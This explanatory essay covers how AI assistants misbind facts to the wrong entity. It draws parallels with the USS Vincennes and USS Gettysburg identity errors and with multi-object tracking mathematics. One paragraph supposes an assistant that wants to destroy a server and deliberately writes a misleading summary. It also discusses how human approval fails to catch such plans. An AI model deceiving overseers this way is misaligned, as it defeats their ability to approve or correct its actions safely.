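# When AI assistants bind facts to the wrong entity and mislead their overseers

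## What does it mean to bind a fact to the wrong entity?

Misbinding is the error of attaching a fact to the wrong entity, such as attributing one patient's diagnosis to another patient or a company's debts to its rival. AI assistants make this error when they summarise records, answer questions about meetings or carry out tasks. The people who rely on them can find it hard to spot because the fact and the entity are both real, and only the link between them is false.

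A company has two servers, Ash and Elm. Ash holds customer orders and has a backup from last night. Elm is an old test machine due for deletion. An administrator asks an AI assistant for the status of both servers, and it replies that Elm has a backup from last night and Ash is due for deletion. Both names and both statuses appear in the company's records, but the assistant has matched each status to the wrong server. The administrator keeps Elm and deletes Ash, losing every order placed since the backup.

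The assistant's reply is a *state summary*, a report on the current state of several entities. The administrator is its *overseer*, the person who relies on the report to decide, approve or intervene. An *entity* is any particular thing that facts can be about, such as a server, a person, an aircraft or a patient record. An *identifier* is a name, number or code used to refer to one entity, and its *referent* is the entity it refers to on a given occasion. The referent can change. "Elm" may name one machine in January and another in June, and "the old server" may mean Ash in one conversation and Elm in the next. A *binding* is the link between a fact and the entity that a report presents it as being about.

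The term "binding" comes from psychology, where it refers to the problem of how people see an object's features as belonging to that object and not to its neighbour. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) applies the term to text. If a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, it needs to know both capitals and also connect Bob with Bangkok to answer where he lives.

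Sometimes the wording of an instruction does not determine which entity it refers to. An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" may have several people called Alex in its address book. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) uses the term "candidate set" for the entities that remain plausible after the agent has used everything in the instruction and its records. If more than one Alex remains, the request is ambiguous, and an agent that picks one is guessing, even if it picks the right one.

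### How many ways there are to be wrong

Suppose a summary covers *n* entities and gives a different value for each. The first entity could receive any of *n* values, the second any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on, which makes *n*! (*n* factorial) possible pairings, only one of which is right. Two entities have 2 pairings, five have 120, and ten have 3,628,800. In *Fourier Theoretic Probabilistic Inference over Permutations*, Huang, Guestrin and Guibas (2009) treat tracking people in a room the same way. Each pairing is a permutation, which assigns all the identities at once. They point out that specifying the probability of every permutation takes *n*! − 1 numbers, too many to store for all but very small groups.

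Because the assignment is joint, one wrong binding in this picture implies at least one other. If Ash has received Elm's status, Elm must have received some other server's. The smallest possible error is a swap between two entities, and ten entities allow 45 possible swaps.

Swapping values between entities changes neither the list of names nor the list of values. Someone who had only those two lists could not tell the correct summary of Ash and Elm from the disastrous one, and a check that looks up each name and each value separately will pass both. The lists don't record which value belongs to which name. For two servers, that pairing is one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question; for ten, it is about 22 bits.

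Real summaries differ from this picture, and not always for the worse. Values can repeat. If nine of ten servers are to be kept and one deleted, there are only ten distinct pairings, and swapping two of the nine does no harm. Entities also have more than one fact each, and each kind of fact can be swapped separately, so a pair of servers with three facts each can be described in eight ways. If only one fact is swapped, the summary may describe a busy order database as due for deletion, which an attentive administrator might question. Swapping all three is harder to notice because it produces a coherent description of the wrong machine.

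### Kinds of misbinding

The Ash and Elm case is a *swap*, in which two entities exchange facts or identifiers. A swap can occur within a single phrase. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a classification of errors in AI summaries of dialogues, gives the example of a summary that keeps all the ingredients of a recipe but changes "roasted beets and potato salad" to "roasted potato and beet salad".

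In a *merger*, facts about two or more entities appear as facts about one. For example, a summary says that "the server" holds customer orders and is due for deletion, but Ash holds the orders and Elm is due for deletion. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found a merger in a biography of Dick Hanley written by a Llama 2 model. The biography combined the 1936 birth of a swimmer of that name with the 1970 death of a figure in American football. Wikipedia supports every fact in the paragraph, but no one real man fits them all. Chiang and Lee call the real person an "entity" and the character a reader perceives an "individual", so a merger is one individual made from several entities. Mentioning two namesakes in the same text is harmless if the reader can tell them apart. Another model output in their study separately described the lives of two men called Joseph F.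 Smith, a church president born in 1838 and a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920.

A *stale binding* attaches a fact to an entity it used to be true of. For example, the company decides on Tuesday to keep Elm after all, but on Wednesday the assistant still lists Elm as due for deletion. An assistant can make this error without confusing two entities.

Names can also be reused. If the company scraps Elm and gives its name to a new machine, an old order to delete Elm now refers to the replacement. This *reuse of an identifier* can also produce a merger, when the histories of the two machines are combined under one name. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a precaution against reuse. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had lost several hours of data and restored its database from an older copy. New records would have received ID numbers that the lost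 ones had already used, so the engineers moved every ID counter forward by 100,000.

In the last kind, the assistant credits *evidence from one entity to another*. The company tests Ash's backup by restoring it, and the assistant cites the successful test as proof that Elm's backup works. Elm's backup may work, but the overseer is wrong to feel sure of that, because nobody has tested it.

### Invention, omission and deception

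Much writing on AI errors would call all of these errors hallucinations, and under a broad definition they are. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the source of truth for the task. The swapped summary has two such claims. The paper also describes a common division between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, and *extrinsic* ones, which can't be verified from the source. The swap is intrinsic because it contradicts the company's records. The Dick Hanley case is harder to classify because "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of one man and false of the other. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on how the paragraph is divided into claims, which Liu and colleagues leave to whoever designs the evaluation.

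Calling a swap a hallucination is defensible, but it hides a difference in how the error can be detected. A search of the records will expose an invented server name but not a swapped one, because the swapped one is a real name. Ramnath and colleagues group both errors under hallucination but label them separately. They use "speaker misattribution" and "wrong linking" for real material joined wrongly, and "extrinsic conversation" for things nobody said, such as a side of greens added to a request for steak and mushrooms.

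In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) had the language model Gemini 3 Flash name the speakers in transcripts of Californian city council meetings, and compared its answers with those of research assistants for 1,300 speakers. The model and the research assistants both gave a name for 960 of them. In 125 cases the names were completely different, and in 86% of those the model's name occurred elsewhere in the same transcript. Martin and Venugopal conclude that the model had mostly put a real speaker's name on the wrong stretch of speech. That is plausible, but the research assistants were also working from the transcript, so some of the 125 errors may be theirs. The model's instructions also prohibited inventing names, which may have made its mistakes more likely to be misattributions. For another 128 speakers only the model supplied a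 name, and some of those names could be inventions.

Omission is a separate failure, and in some settings a more common complaint. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* draws on 147 sets of comments from ten physicians who used AI summaries of patient records. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucination. An overseer who knows that there are two servers can notice that one status is missing and ask about it, but swapped statuses leave no gap to notice. Omission can also lead readers to confuse two entities. If a report leaves out the word "swimmer" after one Dick Hanley's name, the reader loses the detail that distinguished him from the other.

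Deception also differs from misbinding because it concerns why a false statement was made, while misbinding concerns only how a report relates to the world. An assistant that wanted to destroy Ash could write the same summary as one that had confused two lines of a log, and a reader could not tell from the text which had happened. A reader might be able to tell from a pattern over many reports, since deceptive errors should keep serving the same end, and there is no reason to expect that of errors caused by confusion.

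### A sound decision about the wrong machine

The administrator who deleted Ash made no mistake in reasoning. The policy was to delete the machine due for deletion, and the summary listed Ash as that machine. Thinking harder about the summary would not have helped, because nothing in it looked wrong. The administrator could have caught the error only by checking the original records or the machine itself.

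This is a problem for a common way of making AI systems safe, having a person approve whatever they do. Approval protects against a bad plan if the person can recognise one, but a misbound plan is a good plan for a different target. Suresh Babu and Indukuri also separate the plan from its target, for agents that act through software tools. They define an entity binding failure as the case where the agent chooses the correct tool (*t* = *t*\*) but acts on an entity other than the intended one (*ê* ≠ *e*\*). A test that checks only the choice of tool scores that case as a success. They also weight each failure by the kind of action, from low for reading the wrong document to critical for deleting, cancelling or closing the wrong thing, which is the class Ash falls in.

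People also make this mistake without AI. The GitLab outage began when an engineer tried to empty the data directory of a standby database, db2, as a step towards getting it to copy the main database, db1, again. This was a reasonable thing to do to db2, but the engineer was working on db1. The engineer stopped the process a second or two after noticing, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted. GitLab later estimated that it had lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

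The damage can also be gradual. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation-as-Search* that organisations increasingly treat the answers of AI meeting assistants as the record of what people agreed. They warn that a commitment credited to the wrong person can carry over into later decisions. For example, a manager might plan around a colleague who never promised anything, while the person who did promise hears no more about it. The study identified eight failure types. The three most common, which included misattributed speech, made up over 60% of the failures.

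Two older fields have long experience with the same difficulty. Engineers who track many moving objects have to decide which new measurement belongs to which object. Huang and colleagues describe how, after two people pass close together and separate, their positions can be perfectly distinct while their identities are uncertain. In the swapped summary, too, the facts are good but it is uncertain which entity each one belongs to. Tracking research also offers mathematical methods for handling identity and a practice of carrying uncertainty forward until a new observation resolves it. Combat identification, which means telling friendly, hostile and civilian contacts apart, shows how people decide quickly from a display that has already tied a set of readings to a single symbol. Investigators have thoroughly examined its failures, including the destruction of an Iranian airliner by the American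 cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. Neither field can show how a language model comes to confuse Ash with Elm, because radar doesn't process grammar and a model reading a log doesn't have hills blocking its view. The comparison is useful for understanding what happens after the confusion, when a report looks complete and someone has to act on it.

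## How have identity errors misled military commanders?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine trip from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly from takeoff until the missiles hit, and its computers held the right height, speed and transponder code. But information that belonged to other aircraft misled the crew, although people still disagree about how much of it there was and how much it mattered.

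The main record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The team used the crew's testimony and the ship's data tapes to reconstruct much of the episode to the second. Two of Fogarty's superiors added comments: General George Crist, head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

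### What an IFF reply can prove

In IFF, a ship or aircraft sends a radio query, and the transponder of any aircraft that receives it sends back a code. The queries come in several modes. Mode II is military, while Mode III is open to all aircraft. Air traffic controllers use Mode III to assign each flight a four-digit code, and the tower at Bandar Abbas gave Flight 655 the code 6760. Mode C returns the aircraft's altitude. Mode IV is encrypted, so only a friend with the right key can answer it. Fogarty wrote that no code outside Mode IV is enough to decide whether to fire, and that Mode III is the least reliable because any aircraft can send it.

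Despite their name, "identification friend or foe" systems cannot positively identify a foe. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence may mean an enemy, an airliner without the encryption key, a friend with a broken transponder, or a fault in the interrogating equipment.

A Mode II or Mode III reply also contains no position, so the ship has to work out where it came from using the antenna's direction and the delay. Radio waves take about 12 microseconds to travel one nautical mile and back, so a reply from 40 miles away arrives roughly half a millisecond after the query. To read the code of one particular aircraft, an operator can set a *range gate*, which makes the equipment ignore replies from outside a chosen range of distances. The gate then binds the code to the aircraft. If the gate is in the wrong place, the operator reads a genuine code from one aircraft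 and attributes it to another.

### A military code from the airfield

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a military and civilian airfield, at 06:47 Greenwich time, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes was then 47 nautical miles away, in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas in the previous week or so. Under the local rules, American ships labelled every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone had read its transponder.

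The ship had two ways of reading IFF. Once a minute, its main computers queried the aircraft they were tracking and filed each reply under a track number. The only identity code they filed for the airliner was the civilian one, 6760. The identification supervisor, who classified contacts, also had a separate indicator, and the computers didn't always match its readings to a track. The supervisor selected the airliner on the screen as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator's range gate stayed over Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand.

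The indicator then showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. Fogarty concluded that the code had come from somewhere else, probably a military aircraft on the airfield, and named an F-14, an F-4 fighter and a C-130 transport as candidates. A transponder on the ground would normally be below the ship's horizon at that distance, but that morning a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much further than usual, an effect called *ducting*.

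Nobody ever identified the aircraft that sent the code, so this part of the explanation is an inference from the position of the gate and the weather. Crist called it plausible and Crowe called it a possibility. There is much stronger evidence that the code did not come from Flight 655. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment, and the ship's tapes, the crew of a nearby frigate and American intelligence all indicated that the flight was sending the civilian code.

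The crew had a chance to catch the mistake almost at once. After the announcement, another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply. This did not change the coordinator's mind. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian modes too, so the reply did not rule out a fighter. But a fighter that had answered in Mode II a minute earlier would probably have done so again unless its pilot had switched the mode off, so the lack of a second Mode II reply should have raised some doubt.

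The crew may also have trusted the F-14 label because they wrongly believed the ship's signals intelligence room had reported it. Several people remembered hearing "F-14" from that room, but the operator there denied having said it. Fogarty thought the room probably had raised the alert, while Crist noted the denial and traced the identification to the supervisor. If Crist was right, the crew mistook one person's opinion for two independent ones. By 06:50 an operator had put the tag "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on a large display in front of the commanders.

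Some of the crew were unsure what the contact was. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the schedule of civilian flights, but the sailor found no match. Cox attributes this partly to the darkness of the control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. At 06:51 an officer standing behind the captain, Will Rogers, called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

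The same confusion weakened the ship's attempts to warn the airliner. Operators gave its course and speed but called it an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", and later an "Iranian F-14". An Airbus pilot had no reason to answer a message addressed to an F-14. Only one warning was clearly meant for Flight 655 alone, according to the Navy's report to the international aviation authority, cited in an August 1993 article in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. The frigate USS Sides sent that warning about 40 seconds before the missile launch. According to Fogarty's timeline, the Sides included the transponder code, the one detail that would have told a pilot the call was for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening on that frequency.

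### What was 4474 doing?

The other possible identity error concerns an aircraft's track number. American and allied ships shared their radar tracks over a data link called Link 11, so that they could all refer to an aircraft by the same four digits. Each ship took its numbers from its own block to avoid clashes. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the block as 4400 to 4576 for the Vincennes and 3400 to 3576 for the Sides.

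The Vincennes reported the airliner as track 4474. The Sides also reported it, but as 4131, a number from the wrong block. The computers on the Vincennes matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Then a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the link with its own track 4474, a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. Fogarty's timeline gives the following sequence.

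| Greenwich time | What 4474 referred to | What 4131 referred to |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Flight 655 | Not yet in use |
| 06:48 | Nothing | Flight 655 |
| 06:51 | A friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman | Flight 655 |
| 06:53:45 at the latest | Nothing | Flight 655 |

Merging two numbers for one aircraft was sensible, since the alternative was to show it twice. But the system gave no alert when it merged them, and someone who had learned the old number could go on using it. The computers also kept an internal number for each track, which operators couldn't see. The airliner's internal number stayed the same from first detection to impact.

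Rogers later argued that this had misled him. He told Dotterway that he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. An operator typed the four digits on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and called up the other aircraft, a US Navy A-6 jet. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, when Flight 655 was climbing through about 10,000 feet at 360 knots. Cox accepts this account and writes that the answer was true "but for the wrong aircraft". He and Dotterway disagree about how the A-6 got the number. Cox writes that the computer reassigned it, while Dotterway writes that the destroyer USS Spruance had given 4474 to the A-6 by coincidence and the Manchester passed it on.

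Fogarty did not mention this explanation in his report, which came out within weeks of the disaster. He rejected a different one, writing that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the link and that a "track crossover" had therefore not occurred. That finding does not refute Rogers's argument that 4131 always referred to the airliner and the problem arose because 4474 no longer referred to it.

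### Three explanations for a descent that never happened

In the last half minute before Rogers turned the firing key, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported over the voice circuit that the airliner was descending, and several other crew members later remembered low altitudes. But the tapes show that it climbed continuously from the runway to 13,500 feet. Fogarty's team could not reconcile the crew's accounts with the tapes.

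Fogarty offered two explanations. The first, which he took from Navy medical specialists, was that the crew, under the stress of a gun battle, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack they already expected. The second was that listeners had confused two numbers for the same aircraft. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude. The mistake would have been easy to make because the airliner was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away.

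Rogers's account adds a third possibility, that some of the reports described the A-6. The best evidence is on the tapes, which show that someone at a fire-control console selected track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. That person would have seen an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. So at least one person looked up the old number after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. Two other operators remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit, so those figures fit the A-6 much better.

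Dotterway tried to strengthen the case with statistics. She collected 18 altitudes that twelve crew members remembered, set aside two that seemed out of place and seven that were within 2,000 feet of the airliner's recorded height, and fitted a line to the rest. Those nine altitudes fell steeply over time, with a correlation of −0.84. Adding the recorded reading for the A-6 strengthened the correlation to −0.90, and she concluded that the crew had been watching two aircraft.

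I don't think this can carry much weight.

Removing the memories that match a climb leaves a descent. The slope also depends heavily on a single recollection, of 12,000 feet at a range of 25 miles, and without it the correlation drops to about −0.46. Four of the nine altitudes are 7,700 or 7,800 feet, and Fogarty had a different explanation for one recollection of 7,800. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

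The timing also casts doubt on Rogers's account. The computers dropped track 4474 no later than 06:53:45, forty seconds after the operator looked it up. The coordinator's reports of a descent began at about that time or just after, so they can't have been fresh readings of the A-6. Fogarty also concluded that the heights passed to Rogers over the voice circuit were correct until 06:53:45, but Rogers's account puts the false answer about a minute earlier. Nobody can check what was said, because the ship did not record that circuit. On the other hand, two operators remembered the descent starting when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, when 4474 referred to the A-6.

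Someone aboard most likely did look up the wrong aircraft. The evidence that the answer reached Rogers is his own memory. If it did reach him, it could have first suggested a dive, but the reports of one must have continued for another reason. Either of Fogarty's two explanations could still account for that.

### Would the captain have fired anyway?

The U.S. Naval Institute article raises another objection to Rogers's account. At 06:51, with the airliner 28 miles away, the Vincennes told headquarters that it meant to fire at 20 miles unless the contact turned back. By Rogers's own timing, the confusion over 4474 came later, so it can't have caused that first decision. This is correct, but Rogers waited to fire until the airliner was about half that distance away, and the reports of a dive arrived while he was waiting.

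Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much those reports mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that they had determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and wasn't answering, and Rogers had very little time. He also doubted that the Mode II code had been decisive, since without it the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty, whose view was closer to Crist's, thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on the ship's computers alone.

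Events aboard the Sides, 18 miles away, support Crist. Its captain, David Carlson, had much the same radar picture and had heard the same F-14 label. He judged the contact to be no threat because it was slow, climbing and sending out no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship in this way. So the label alone was not enough to convince an experienced officer that he was seeing an attack, and the contact's height helped persuade him otherwise. Carlson kept his judgement to himself because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser knew something he didn't. This kind of deference also affects people who work with AI.

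If Crowe's argument is right, the identity error began with the rule that assumed every aircraft from Iran was an enemy, rather than with the operators who misread the code and the altitude. Crist ordered a correction to that rule.

The misidentification persisted after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. At 07:19 the crew reported shooting down an F-14, and headquarters passed this on as a confirmed kill. A fuller message that afternoon still described the target as an F-14 with the Mode II code 1100, descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. By then headquarters knew that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai.

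### USS Gettysburg and the meaning of silence

On the night of 21 December 2024, another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew had ejected. The other passed within a plane-length or two of the second jet. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

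Air Force Times described the Navy's 152-page investigation when it came out in December 2025. The crew of the Gettysburg had reason to expect an attack, because Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to hit Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023 and responded faster than expected to American strikes that evening. At least one of the jets looked to the crew like an incoming anti-ship missile.

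IFF should have shown that the jets were friendly, and so should Link 16, a data link on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had regular outages, including one of about three hours that evening, and the strike group had left a series of IFF faults largely unrepaired. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working, along with distractions among the watch team. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. With nothing to show that they were friendly, the two Super Hornets were labeled "unknown".

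A crew that doesn't know its IFF has failed can misjudge a contact that doesn't reply. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 900 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles approach a ship, and that a working IFF gets a reply from 98% of the friendly aircraft. Then 18 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles don't reply, so a contact that doesn't reply has only about a 15% chance of being friendly. If the IFF is dead, none of the 1,000 contacts reply, and the chance is 90%, the same as before the query. The crew sees no reply in both cases, so if they believe the IFF is working, they will treat the lack of a reply as strong evidence of a threat when it is no evidence.

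They can avoid this without being sure of the fault. In the same example, a one-in-five chance that the IFF is down brings the probability of a friend back up to 66%. The belief that all the jets had landed did even more harm, because it removed the 900 friends from the calculation. And since the crew also expected friends to show up on Link 16, a blank there could seem to confirm the blank on IFF.

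The correction came from outside the ship's systems. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," and a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a missile. The officer in charge of the group's watch still did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators attributed only part of the error to equipment. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, the plan for that night's air defence had not reached every unit, and the captain was surprised to learn that strike aircraft had switched to defending the ships. A crew that knew more about which aircraft were in the air might have questioned the blank. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025. The public version of the report leaves out many of the conclusions.

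### An old label in Minab

In February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A target database had reportedly kept a military label on the building after it became a school, which would make the label a stale binding. An analyst had reportedly noticed the error and entered a correction, but in a system with no connection to that database.

AI's role is disputed, and some commentators blame people rather than AI. The reported facts can be explained without AI, since a human planner who trusted the database would have seen the same label as a computer program. Software could have made matters worse by leaving less time for review, or helped by comparing the label with recent images of the site, but an out-of-date entry is not evidence of either.

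### Asking again is not enough

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Rogers wrote in his memoir that he asked for confirmation of the military code just before he authorised the missiles, and that his crew confirmed it. The code was real, so it would have been more useful to ask how far away the aircraft that sent it had been.

Asking for the position of track 4474 along with its height would have helped, because the A-6 was 110 miles to the south-east and the airliner about 20 miles to the north-north-east, too far apart to be confused. Such checks would not have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who had no reply to trace and no number to look up. They needed to query an aircraft they already knew to be friendly and see whether it answered. In Minab, according to the reported facts, the location was right but the description was out of date, so the useful check was when somebody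 had last confirmed what the building was.

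## Why do tracking systems swap the identities of objects?

The computers on the Vincennes tracked Flight 655 correctly, and the confusion arose among the people and equipment around them. But tracking software can also confuse two objects on its own, usually by swapping their labels when they come close together and then separate. Engineers have worked on tracking many objects at once since at least the 1970s, and they can often calculate how much doubt a close pass creates and how much of it a later observation removes.

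### Predict, measure, associate, update

A tracking system receives measurements at regular intervals. These are radar echoes or, in video, *detections*, the rectangles that a separate program draws around each person or vehicle in a frame. A detection shows where an object is but not which object it is, so the system has to join detections from successive frames into *tracks*, running estimates of where each object is and how it is moving.

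A tracking system works by repeating a loop. First it predicts where each object should be by now, given its last position and speed. Many systems use a Kalman filter, which also calculates how far off the prediction is likely to be. When new measurements arrive, the system chooses which measurement to assign to which track, a step engineers call *data association*. Finally it updates each track, moving the estimated position from the predicted one towards the measured one and correcting the speed. For a typical sports broadcast, the loop runs 25 times a second.

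Swaps happen at the association step. In a made-up example, a camera follows two people, A as track 1 and B as track 2. The system scores each pairing of a track with a detection from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted and detected rectangles overlap. While A and B are far apart, each prediction overlaps only one detection, so only one matching makes sense. As they pass each other, the scores might look like this.

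| | Detection X | Detection Y |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Track 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Giving X to track 1 and Y to track 2 scores 0.80 + 0.77 = 1.57. The opposite assignment scores 0.78 + 0.75 = 1.53. The system takes the higher total, but a shadow that lowered the 0.80 to 0.75 would have reversed the result.

The gap between the two totals shrinks quickly as objects approach each other. Suppose the system measures bad fit by squared distance, and the two people are walking along a line. The totals for the two assignments then differ by twice the product of the distance between the predictions and the distance between the detections. If both distances are two metres, the difference is 8, and if both are 20 centimetres, it is 0.08. The choice becomes less clear because the difference shrinks a hundredfold when the people are ten times closer, while the measurement errors stay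 about the same size.

If the system wrongly assigns B's detection to track 1, the update moves track 1 to B's real position. Within a few frames, track 1 also has B's speed and direction, so its next prediction fits B well and nothing in the later positions looks odd. The screen shows two dots in the right places with the wrong numbers beside them, which is the same kind of error as the swapped report on Ash and Elm.

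Appearance can help tell objects apart, so many video trackers store a numerical description of how each object looks and add the similarity to the score. But when two people pass close together, one partly hides the other, and a rectangle around one contains some of both. Ju, Zhao and Namiki (2026), in *FC-Track*, point out that updating the stored descriptions during the overlap contaminates them. This makes a swap harder to detect. FC-Track stops updating a person's description when another rectangle covers more than 30% of that person's rectangle. After a heavier overlap, it compares the new detection with both saved descriptions and reassigns it if it looks much more like the other person.

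Some newer trackers have no explicit table of scores. A neural network carries a list of numbers for each object from frame to frame, and matching happens inside the network. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) examined such trackers on videos of dancers and athletes and found that an object's numbers changed more abruptly in the frames before a switch than during stable tracking. A crowded scene could cause both the jump and the switch, so the jump may only be a warning sign. (Language models also lack an explicit association step, and they link facts to entities in yet another way.)

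### Keeping a probability for each identity

An observer can know where every aircraft is without knowing which one is which. *Multiple target tracking based on sets of trajectories* (García-Fernández, Svensson and Morelande, 2016) gives the example of two planes that fly around for a while. An observer may know exactly where both are now and still want to know the probability that the plane over city B was over city A earlier.

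*Identity management* separates the problem of identity from that of tracking. Alongside its tracks, the system keeps a probability for each way of assigning the known identities to them. When tracks cross, the probability spreads over more assignments, and a sighting that helps identify an object concentrates it again. This approach suits networks in which most sensors detect only positions. Huang, Guestrin and Guibas note in *Efficient Inference for Distributions on Permutations* that it may be cheaper and less intrusive to identify people only when they pass certain sensors than to identify them everywhere.

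Before A and B crossed, A was on track 1 and B was on track 2. Based on their movements, the system assigns a probability of 0.7 to "no swap" and 0.3 to "swap". A camera then briefly records a red jacket on track 1. Both people sometimes wear red, but this sighting is four times as likely if the person on track 1 is B. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how likely the sighting would be in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

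| | Before the glimpse | Relative likelihood | Product | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap: A on track 1, B on track 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.37 |
| Swap: B on track 1, A on track 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2/1.9 ≈ 0.63 |

The probability of a swap has risen from 0.3 to about 0.63, so the system should now favour the opposite labels. The probability that A is on track 2 has risen by the same amount, although nobody looked at track 2, because if B is on track 1, A must be on track 2.

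A second glimpse of equal strength would raise the probability of a swap to 0.87 if it were independent of the first. But two frames of the same jacket in the same light are almost the same evidence, so counting both in full would overstate the probability. The Vincennes crew may have made a similar mistake when they counted one person's opinion as two.

A second crossing makes the identities less certain. Suppose that after the first glimpse A and B cross again, with the same 0.3 chance of a swap. The labels are now wrong if exactly one of the two crossings swapped them, which has a probability of 0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3, or about 0.55. Each further crossing removes 60% of the remaining distance from an even chance. After enough crossings without a sighting, the labels carry almost no information about which object is which, though the position estimates are as accurate as before.

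With more people, identifying one person can also identify the others. Huang and colleagues describe a room with a camera only at the entrance. Alice enters as track 1, Bob as track 2 and Cathy as track 3. Tracks 1 and 2 pass close together, and later tracks 1 and 3 do. The identities may have been swapped each time, so four arrangements are possible. In order of track number, they are Alice, Bob, Cathy; Bob, Alice, Cathy; Cathy, Bob, Alice; and Cathy, Alice, Bob. Then the person on track 1 leaves, and the camera shows that it is Bob. Only one of the four arrangements has Bob on track 1, so Alice must be on track 2 and Cathy on track 3.

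*Joint Identification of Multiple Tracked Targets* (Schaub, 2017) makes the same point about ships and aircraft. Strong evidence that a particular vessel is in one place makes it less likely to be the vessel on a distant track. A system that identifies each track separately ignores this information.

This reasoning depends on a fixed list of candidates. If a third person could have entered unseen while A and B were crossing, "B is on track 1" would no longer imply "A is on track 2". Schaub handles this by adding hidden tracks for objects that exist but have produced no measurements.

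### What an approximation throws away

The camera system that Huang and colleagues tested had to follow 11 people, who can be matched to 11 tracks in 39,916,800 ways. The most direct method of updating the probability of every matching takes a number of steps proportional to the square of that figure, about 1.6 quadrillion. A faster exact method ran out of memory in their experiments beyond eight people, so any practical system has to store less than the full set of probabilities.

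Their solution borrows from Fourier analysis, which describes a sound as a sum of slow and fast waves. Removing the fastest waves leaves a smoother version of the sound that takes less space to store. A set of probabilities over assignments of people to tracks also has slow and fast components. The slowest is the same for every assignment, and the fastest changes sign whenever two labels trade places. Keeping only the constant and the next slowest components is equivalent to keeping a table of the probability that each person is on each track. If each crossing in the room had an even chance of swapping the two people, the table just before Bob left would look like this.

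| | Alice | Bob | Cathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Track 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Track 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Every row adds up to 1 because each track has one person on it, and every column adds up to 1 because each person is on one track. For 11 people, the table has 121 entries instead of nearly 40 million.

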